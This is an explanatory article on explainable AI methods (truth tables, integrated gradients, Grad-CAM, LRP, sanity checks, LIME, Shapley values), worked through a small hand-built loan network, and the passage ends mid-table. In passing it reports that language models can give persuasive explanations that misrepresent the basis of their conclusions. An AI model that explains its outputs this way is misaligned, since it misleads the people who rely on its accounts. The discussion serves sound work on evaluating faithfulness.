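# Explaining neural networks to experts and to everyone else: what technical and symbolic methods offer and where they fail

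## What it means to explain a neural network, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods meant to make the outputs or workings of an AI system understandable to people. Demand for these methods grew with neural networks, the models behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and many scoring tools in medicine and finance. Early expert systems followed rules that people had written and could read, whereas a neural network runs on numbers set by a training procedure and contains no written reasons for refusing a loan or flagging a scan. Of the many explanation methods researchers have proposed, some report mathematical facts about the network, while others give rules or reasons in words. How much either kind helps people who have never studied the mathematics of networks remains disputed.

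### What a network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small functions called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number (a weight), adds the products and another fixed number (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give essentially this definition and use the word "architecture" for the number of neurons, their arrangement and the choice of activation function. The weights and biases specify one network among those the architecture allows. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number a neuron outputs for a particular input is its activation.

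Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights of such a model. In supervised training, developers supply examples labelled with the right answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and the algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. The developers then test the network on data held back from training. If it does well, they normally put it to use, whether or not anyone can say what it has learned.

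### The loan network

A network small enough to check by hand makes all this easier to discuss. It has three yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (I), no missed payments (P) and savings (S). Two neurons, A and B, stand between the inputs and the output:

A = ReLU(2I + P + S − 2)

B = ReLU(2I + P + S − 3)

output = A − B

This network is a teaching example made by hand, not trained. Each applicant is a triple (I, P, S) of binary values, so there are eight possible applicants. An output of 1 means approve and 0 means refuse.

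| I | P | S | 2I + P + S | A | B | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | approve |

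The three approvals are exactly the cases with steady income and at least one of the other two inputs, so the network computes "I and (P or S)". Neuron B matters only in the last row, where A reaches 2 and B lowers the output to 1.

Later sections apply each method to the same applicant, (1,1,1), so that a reader can compare the results. This applicant has income, a clean payment record and savings, but income and either of the other two would have been enough for approval. The question "Why did the network approve this person?" therefore has more than one defensible answer, and the methods give different answers.

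### Why the weights are not an explanation

Ten numbers define the loan network: six weights on the inputs, two biases, and the weights +1 and −1 that connect A and B to the output. A reader can see all ten, but what can the reader learn from them?

The weights alone are a misleading guide to the network's decisions. Steady income has a weight of 2, and a clean payment record and savings each have a weight of 1, so the applicants (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) both reach a total of 2. This suggests that income counts for as much as the other two inputs together. But an applicant cannot be approved without steady income, and an applicant who has it needs only one of the other two. This asymmetry comes from the weights and biases together, so it cannot be read from any single weight or bias.

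The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary, because ReLU(kz) equals k times ReLU(z) for any positive number k. If we multiply the input weights and biases of A and B by ten and divide the two output weights by ten, the weight on income becomes 20, but every applicant gets the same decision as before.

A truth table can help explain a small network, but it doubles in length with each yes/no input. At thirty inputs it has more than a billion rows, and practical networks have far more inputs than that, most of them not yes/no. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. Yet after training, even researchers who have every weight and can inspect any activation cannot say how the network tells a cat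 from a dog.

Their argument depends on whether what a network has learned can be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much of what a capable network has learned resembles Go, because the world that supplied the training data has no short description either. They allow that somebody may yet find an intermediate language that makes trained networks readable, and some research since 2019 has looked for one. But if they are even partly right, any explanation of a large network that is short enough to read will leave something out, and the choice of what to omit is important.

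Philosophers call the problem epistemic opacity, a notion that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. For deep networks, it mainly means that humans cannot follow the computations in any reasonable time. The same paper distinguishes this from opacity that arises when an owner restricts access to a model, and from opacity that exists only for some users. Similarly, Stein and Raidl point out that a network's designers may not understand how it learns, even though they have full access to the learning process.

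These obstacles affect different people, which is easy to forget when a company or a regulator promises "transparency". Publishing the weights ends secrecy, but the network remains too complex for anyone to understand. Publishing them also doesn't help outsiders, meaning people without training in the mathematics of neural networks, who could not interpret the weights even if there were only ten. Outsiders are often experts in something else. A loan officer with twenty years' experience is an outsider, and so, usually, is a judge or a surgeon. The engineer who chose the weights of the loan network is an insider.

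### Kinds of explanation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. Output that explains a system to an engineer may therefore not explain it to a loan officer.

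The survey also separates models that are transparent by design from models that need explaining afterwards. Suppose the bank's software made decisions using the rule "approve if steady income and (no missed payments or savings)". The rule would then be the model, so the explanation would be built in. If the bank instead uses the network, which was not designed to be readable, and an analyst later works out the rule by studying it, the rule is a post hoc explanation.

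Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "The bank refused you because you have no steady income" is local because it explains one output, while the full rule is global because it covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

They also differ in what they are made of. "Changing I from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the total inside neuron A" comes from a technical method, whose output is a mathematical quantity or structure of the network and must be read as such. Symbolic methods produce named concepts joined by logic, rules or program steps, such as the rule "I and (P or S)". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues trace the ideal behind these methods to Michalski's postulate that machine learning should produce symbolic descriptions like those of a human expert, with parts "directly interpretable in natural language". Labels alone do not meet that standard. A bar chart that puts the word "savings" beside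 a number is still technical, because the reader has to know what the number measures.

Faithfulness and plausibility cause the most trouble. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A bank manager who watches the loan network for a while might conclude that it approves anyone with two of the three qualifications. This rule is simple and sounds fair, but it matches the network on only seven of the eight applicants. It fails on (0,1,1), who has a clean record and savings but no steady income. The rule's fidelity, the share of cases in which a simpler stand-in gives the same output as the original, is therefore 7/8. If all the customers had steady income, its fidelity would be perfect and the manager would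 never discover that the rule was wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model. In their example, the confusion arises when developers train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model. The generator learns to write text that sounds like a human explanation, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that convinces without being faithful may be the worst outcome.

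Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that the field relies on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and that their results vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness is debatable even for the loan network. The rule "I and (P or S)" agrees with the network on every applicant, so its fidelity is 8/8, but the network never computes "P or S" as a step. It adds, cuts off at zero and subtracts. The rule is therefore entirely faithful as a statement of which applicants the network approves, but not as a description of the steps in between. Disputes over whether a method is faithful often depend on which of these two senses people mean.

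### Interpretable systems and comprehensible systems

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) address both the division between readers and the division between technical and symbolic methods in a short position paper, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* They searched ten years of conference proceedings and found that research communities used the vocabulary of explanation in different ways. They proposed sorting systems as follows.

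An opaque system maps inputs to outputs by a mechanism that its user cannot see. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand how the mathematics leads from input to output. In a regression model, for example, a user can compare the weights of the inputs. This takes technical knowledge, and deep networks are unlikely to be interpretable by most users. A comprehensible system produces symbols, most often words, along with its output, and the user works out an explanation of the output from those symbols.

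Doran and colleagues illustrate the difference between comprehensible and interpretable systems with a doctor. Like a comprehensible system, she gives a patient the diagnosis and a few high-level indicators from the tests. With colleagues, she can act like an interpretable system and lay out the technical steps from symptoms and test results to the same diagnosis, which they can check. Doran and colleagues conclude that both kinds of system deserve work because the better choice depends on the user's background and purpose.

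However, the analogy is too favorable to machines. A patient can rely on the doctor's simplified account partly because a technical account exists and other doctors could inspect it. But Doran and colleagues explicitly allow a comprehensible system to be opaque underneath. Suppose the bank's screen shows the words "steady income" and "savings" beside each approval. Their definition of comprehensibility doesn't require those words to have any connection with what the network computed, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

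Doran and colleagues themselves point out a second gap. The user has to connect the symbols, and users with different background knowledge may connect them differently. One loan officer might read "savings" as a cushion against a bad month and another as a sign of thrift, though the loan network represents neither idea. Doran and colleagues therefore want the system to make these connections, using a reasoning engine and a store of knowledge about how the concepts relate, and they call only such systems "truly explainable".

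Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) treats comprehensibility as a direct property of a representation that requires no active interpretation, whereas Doran and colleagues leave that interpretation to the user, although Besold co-authored both papers.

### What a person can do afterwards

A definition that says "clear or easy to understand" still needs a test of clarity. A strict test is whether the explanation lets a person do something, such as predict the network's output for a new applicant or notice when the network has gone wrong. The developer's opinion is not an adequate test, and the reader's own report is unreliable because people can feel enlightened by the two-out-of-three rule. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also wants to see whether people can use the explanations they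 are given, and he applies this view to machine discoveries in general. He notes that language models can produce persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions. He adds that an explanation fit for a mathematician may not suit an experimental biologist.

The idea goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 set out three criteria for machine learning. Muggleton and colleagues restate them:

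- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- Strong: in addition, the system gives what it has learned in symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: in addition, the system teaches what it has learned to a human, whose performance then rises above that of a human who studied the data alone.

A network that forecasts loan repayments better as it trains on more past loans meets the weak criterion. If it also printed a rule, it would meet the strong criterion, even if nobody could follow the rule. Only the ultra-strong criterion involves a reader, and it is demanding because it compares that reader with people who study the raw examples alone, who already learn a good deal.

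Muggleton and colleagues measure comprehensibility with a test modelled on the reading tests that schools give to children, in which questions follow a passage. They replace the passage with a small logic program. One example states that John is the father of Mary and Mary is the mother of Harry, defines a relation p1 that holds between a parent and a child, and defines p as p1 applied twice. A reader who sees that p means "grandparent" quickly answers that p holds between John and Harry. Comprehensibility is the mean accuracy with which people classify new, randomly drawn cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again.

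Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the ultra-strong comparison into one number, the explanatory effect:

E_ex = C_ex − C

Here C_ex is the mean score of people who received the machine's explanation, and C is the mean score of people who only studied the examples. An explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if it is negative, meaning that it left people worse off than with no explanation. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version that specifies two separate groups, drawn at random and similar in size, and allows task scores other than accuracy. The value must be above zero and also pass a statistical test.

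An invented example shows how the measure works. Sixty loan officers, all outsiders, are randomly split into two groups of thirty. The examples group studies five of the loan network's past decisions: approvals for (1,1,1) and (1,1,0), and refusals for (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The rule group reads one sentence: "The network approves people who have a steady income and also have either no missed payments or savings." Everyone then puts the material away and predicts the network's decisions in the three remaining cases. The correct answers are approval for (1,0,1) and refusal for (0,1,1) and (0,0,1).

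The five examples fit the true rule, but they fit "any two of the three" and "steady income and no missed payments" equally well. Each of these wrong rules gives the correct answer for two of the three new cases. If 24 people in the examples group settle on one of the wrong rules and six find the true one, the group gives 48 + 18 = 66 correct answers out of 90, so C is 0.73. If 27 people in the rule group get everything right, while three misread "and also" as "or" and get only one case right each, that group gives 81 + 3 = 84 correct answers out of 90, so C_ex is 0.93 and E_ex is 18/90, or 0.20.

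Thirty more loan officers could be given the formula with its two ReLU terms, which is completely faithful, instead of the sentence. If most of them cannot follow it and the group answers 54 of 90 questions correctly, E_ex for the formula is (54 − 66)/90, or −0.13, which makes it a harmful explanation. Thirty engineers might well do better with the formula than with the five examples. Because E_ex always applies to a particular group of people, it is suitable for comparing insiders with outsiders. The section "What experiments show about who understands" covers the trials that have used it.

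It has limits. When examples alone teach people nearly everything, C is close to its maximum, so even an excellent explanation can add little. The rule against looking back also makes the results depend on memory, although a loan officer at work would normally have the explanation on the screen.

A subtler difficulty is what counts as a correct answer. Ai and colleagues score people on the task itself, such as choosing the winning move in a game, whereas in the invented case they are scored on predicting the network's output. These measures agree only when the network is right. If a lending network has learned to reject creditworthy borrowers, a good explanation of it may make people better at predicting its decisions but worse at judging loans if they adopt its rule. An auditor would want that explanation, but a trainee loan officer should not learn from it.

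## Heatmaps computed from a network's gradients

Explanations of image models are often heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of a photograph or scan that affected the output most. A heatmap is a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to an output. An image has thousands of inputs, so software shows the numbers as colours. The list for the loan network has only three numbers.

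### Gradients and saturation

The slope for one input is the change in the output divided by a tiny change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes. The loan network's formulas accept values between 0 and 1, although no applicant has such values. With every input at 0.625, the total 2I + P + S is 2.5, so neuron A is active and neuron B is not. Raising I by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, a slope of 2. The other two slopes are 1, so the gradient is (2, 1, 1).

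Software finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training. A plain gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its slope.

At (1,1,1) the total is 4 and both neurons are active. A small change in income changes A and B by the same amount, and the output is the difference between them, so it does not change. The same is true of the other two inputs, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The output stays at 1 for any total of 3 or more. Yet the network would refuse this applicant without steady income.

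The gradient can be zero even for an input that determined the output, a problem researchers call saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output. The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, but a loan applicant rarely wants to know about those.

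### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the slopes along a route that ends at the input. The route starts at a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. For input i, the integrated gradient is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the input, x′ the baseline, F the network's output and ∂F/∂x_i the slope for input i. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input, and the integral is the average slope along that line. A program approximates it by averaging the slopes at a number of points on the line, typically 20 to 300.

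Along the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), the loan network's total rises from 0 to 4. For the first half of the line, neither neuron is active, so the gradient is zero. In the third quarter, only A is active, and the gradient is (2, 1, 1). In the last quarter, B cancels A, so the gradient is zero again. The average gradient over the whole line is a quarter of (2, 1, 1), which gives attributions of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

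These add up to 1, the output at (1,1,1) minus the output at the baseline. This property, completeness, always holds for integrated gradients, because adding up the slopes along a route recovers the total climb. It prevents the failure of the plain gradient, since a change in output has to go to some input. But it leaves open how to divide the change, and that depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Income | No missed payments | Savings | Sum |
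|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The second row compares the applicant with someone who lacks only income, and the third with someone who has income but nothing else. A bank that preferred the third row could truthfully report that income contributed nothing. In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network relied on it.

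Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, but several baselines can meet those criteria. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common choices, including the population average, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state the assumptions behind it.

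*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths also satisfy completeness, so the path is a choice too. If we switch on income first, then the payment record, then savings, the output rises only at the second step and the payment record gets all the credit. Averaging over every such order gives Shapley values, which the next section covers. The straight line at least treats interchangeable inputs, such as P and S, alike.

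### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, is designed for convolutional networks. These networks apply small pattern detectors across the whole image, and each detector yields a feature map, a grid of activations that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and proceeds in three steps:

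1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and compute the slope of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the slopes over each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative values to zero.

Suppose a map for pointed ears has a weight of 0.6 and a map for wheels has a weight of −0.4. A cell with an ear activation of 5 and no wheels gets 3. A cell with a wheel activation of 5 and no ears gets −2, which Grad-CAM changes to 0. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks, and software stretches it over the image. The loan network has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM cannot explain it.

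*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the neuron's total. The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the output score.

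At (1,1,1) the loan network outputs 1, which is A's 2 minus B's 1, so A receives 2 and B receives −1. The inputs contributed 2, 1 and 1 to each neuron, so A passes back (1, 1/2, 1/2) and B passes back (−1/2, −1/4, −1/4). These sum to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the same result as integrated gradients from (0,0,0).

That agreement depends on ignoring the biases. If the biases of −2 and −3 count as contributions, income gets 2 from A and −2 from B, and the contributions to each of the other inputs also cancel. The result for the inputs is then (0, 0, 0), and the whole score goes to the biases. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints and say that algorithms with different results can satisfy them.

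Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For example, with t = 2I + P + S, a network that computes 1 − ReLU(3 − t) + ReLU(2 − t) gives the same output as the loan network for every applicant. But at (1,1,1) both of its ReLU neurons output 0 and the output comes from the constant 1, so LRP passes no relevance back to the inputs. Integrated gradients give the same result for both networks. LRP's dependence on how the function is implemented is a defect if an explanation should be faithful to the network's decisions, but arguably not if it should be faithful to the network's intermediate steps.

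The methods therefore need different things from the network:

| Method | What it needs | Work per explanation | Result at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slopes | one backward pass | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | slopes and a baseline | typically 20 to 300 gradient computations | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) from (0,0,0) |
| Grad-CAM | slopes and feature maps | one forward and part of a backward pass | not applicable |
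| LRP | weights and activations of every layer, and a rule for each kind of layer | one backward pass | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) or (0, 0, 0), depending on the biases |

LRP is harder to apply to transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image models. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), their attention and normalisation steps depend on the input in ways that break the conservation of relevance, so researchers have written special rules for them.

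### What heatmaps are good for

These methods are fast and don't require retraining the network. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that Grad-CAM is typically ten times more efficient than methods that cover up parts of the image and rerun the network.

Selvaraju and colleagues' best example of using Grad-CAM is a network they trained to tell doctors from nurses, with 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had learned to rely on these from the search results, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a network that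 sorted written questions by type. It treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Heatmaps should be just as useful when a network relies on printed text or a marker in the corner of a scan, because these appear in a specific part of the image. A shortcut with no specific location, such as the overall brightness of one hospital's images, would be much harder to see. In the doctor case, a person still had to recognise that the network shouldn't rely on hairstyle.

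### The randomised-weights test

A heatmap that convincingly outlines the bird in a photograph may not reflect what the network learned, because an edge detector can produce a convincing outline without a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. If a map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. In the second, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

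Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation modifies the plain gradient by discarding negative values as the gradient is passed back through the network, which makes cleaner heatmaps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those heatmaps by Grad-CAM's.

With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original after many layers had become random, but the bird stayed visible. This is probably because the formula multiplies each average slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the photograph appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are.

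Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. If a picture contains a single object, a random network may respond to that object too, and a correct map would highlight it for both the trained and the random network. They put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the sanity check.

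Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the test's scoring in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Maps of pure noise score very well because two noise patterns do not resemble each other. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants scored poorly, yet they clearly beat plain and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Binder and colleagues also argue that pixels the lower layers ignore should stay unmarked when only the upper layers are randomised.

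Most of this team had worked on the original LRP paper, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. Their argument about lower layers is weaker against Adebayo and colleagues, who went on to randomise every layer and still saw no change in Guided Backpropagation's maps. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation does cover that case. For a given kind of image, the test can show that a map does not reflect the network's training, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

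Newer methods still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the maps of one LRP variant kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the whole backward calculation instead of the final map, and finds differences between trained and randomised networks even where their maps look alike.

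The main alternative is a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of an image first and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. This test also has the baseline problem, because something has to replace the missing parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried four kinds of removal on a breast MRI model, using a score on which lower is better. When they painted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than a random order at 0.355. When they blocked the patches inside the network's attention computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. The ranking of the methods also changed with the kind of removal. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found the same instability across eight methods, six architectures and four datasets.

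### Heatmaps against radiologists' markings

In medicine, heatmaps can be checked against the areas where experts mark disease. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Of 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the area 88.8% of the time.

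The averages hide large differences between diseases. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the training hospital, but thickening of the lung lining in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

A poor match with the radiologists does not prove that a map is unfaithful. If a network relies on an object's surroundings, a faithful map will highlight them, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a strange-looking map warns the doctor of a mistake. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest, and checked whether this separated correct findings from false alarms. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps scored 0.484, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the network's confidence scored 0.646. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence never raised the detector's score by more than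 0.011.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap left a slightly higher share of false findings than keeping them all. Chapagai and colleagues tested only this one summary of a map and did not observe doctors using the maps, so a radiologist might still learn more from them.

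Other medical results are mixed. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods on two sets of radiology images, and every method failed at least one of its criteria, which included localisation, repeatability and the randomised-weights test. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as their gaze matched each other's.

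### Where the network looked and what it made of it

At best, a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, not what the network detected there. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that Grad-CAM can easily locate a cat, but that its coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". Similarly, a bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the network detected fluid, an infection or a scar. Chapagai and colleagues offer this as a reason why the maps failed to expose false alarms, since the strong evidence for a wrongly predicted disease is still located in the chest, as it is for a real one.

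Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic that the network uses. For example, a second bank might give 1/2 point for steady income and 1/4 point each for a clean payment record and savings, and approve anyone with at least 1/2 point. For the applicant (1,1,1), integrated gradients from (0,0,0) give the attributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for both this bank's score and the loan network's, so neither a loan officer nor an engineer could tell from them which bank had approved the loan. But the second bank also lends to (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), whom the loan network refuses.

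## Importance scores from simple stand-in models and Shapley values

Gradient methods need access to a network's internals, which a bank that licenses a scoring model from another firm may not have. The bank can still submit applications and record the model's decisions. In their basic forms, LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, need only such queries to produce feature attributions, so they work on neural networks, collections of decision trees or any other model.

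### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, to the region around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear close to one case. The method has five steps:

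1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few parts, and report its coefficients.

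In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² and π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the model, x the original input, z an altered copy and z′ that copy's list of ones and zeros. D is a distance, and the width σ determines how quickly the weights fall. Ω is a complexity penalty, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity for any surrogate with more than a chosen number of parts.

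The loan network has only eight possible inputs, so we can query them all. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

g = −1/4 + 3/4 I + 1/4 P + 1/4 S

Each coefficient is a difference between two approval rates. The network approves three of the four applicants with steady income and none of the four without, so the coefficient for income is 3/4. It approves two of the four with a clean payment record and one of the four without, so the coefficient for payment record is 1/4, and savings work the same way.

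The surrogate exactly matches the network's output in only three of the eight cases. It gives (1,0,0) a score of 1/2 and (0,1,1) a score of 1/4, although the network outputs 0 for both. If the bank treats 1/2 or more as approval, the surrogate wrongly approves (1,0,0), so its fidelity is 7/8. A cut-off of 0.6 would make all eight decisions correct, but fitting the surrogate doesn't produce that cut-off.

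This was a global fit. To make it local to (1,1,1), suppose that each changed input halves a copy's weight. The coefficients become (8/9, 2/9, 2/9). If each change cuts the weight to a quarter, they become (24/25, 4/25, 4/25). As the region narrows, income's coefficient approaches 1 and the others approach 0, because losing income is the only single change that would make this applicant lose the loan. The coefficients therefore depend partly on the width the user chooses.

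Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, and that switching patches on and off cannot explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies. But Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns against relying on a close match, or high fidelity, citing experiments by Guidotti in which explainers overlooked relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

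### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(T) be the output when only the inputs in the group T are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

where M is the number of inputs, |T| is the size of T, and the sum runs over every group T that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of T come before i. So the formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that i makes when it arrives.

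*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values have together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with all inputs known minus the output with none known.
- Symmetry: inputs that make the same difference to every group get the same score.
- Uninformativeness: an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

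In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and proved that Shapley values are the only scores that meet a slightly different list of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input makes at least as much difference to every group of inputs. They showed that LIME's scores, with its usual weights, can violate this condition or fail to add up to the model's output.

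These proofs assume that v is already settled. But the loan network cannot run on two inputs, so someone has to decide what a missing input means. One option is to set it to zero. Another is to average the output over all its possible values, here treated as equally likely:

| Known inputs | v, missing inputs set to 0 | v, missing inputs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3/8 |
| I | 0 | 3/4 |
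| P | 0 | 1/2 |
| S | 0 | 1/2 |
| I and P | 1 | 1 |
| I and S | 1 | 1 |
| P and S | 0 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

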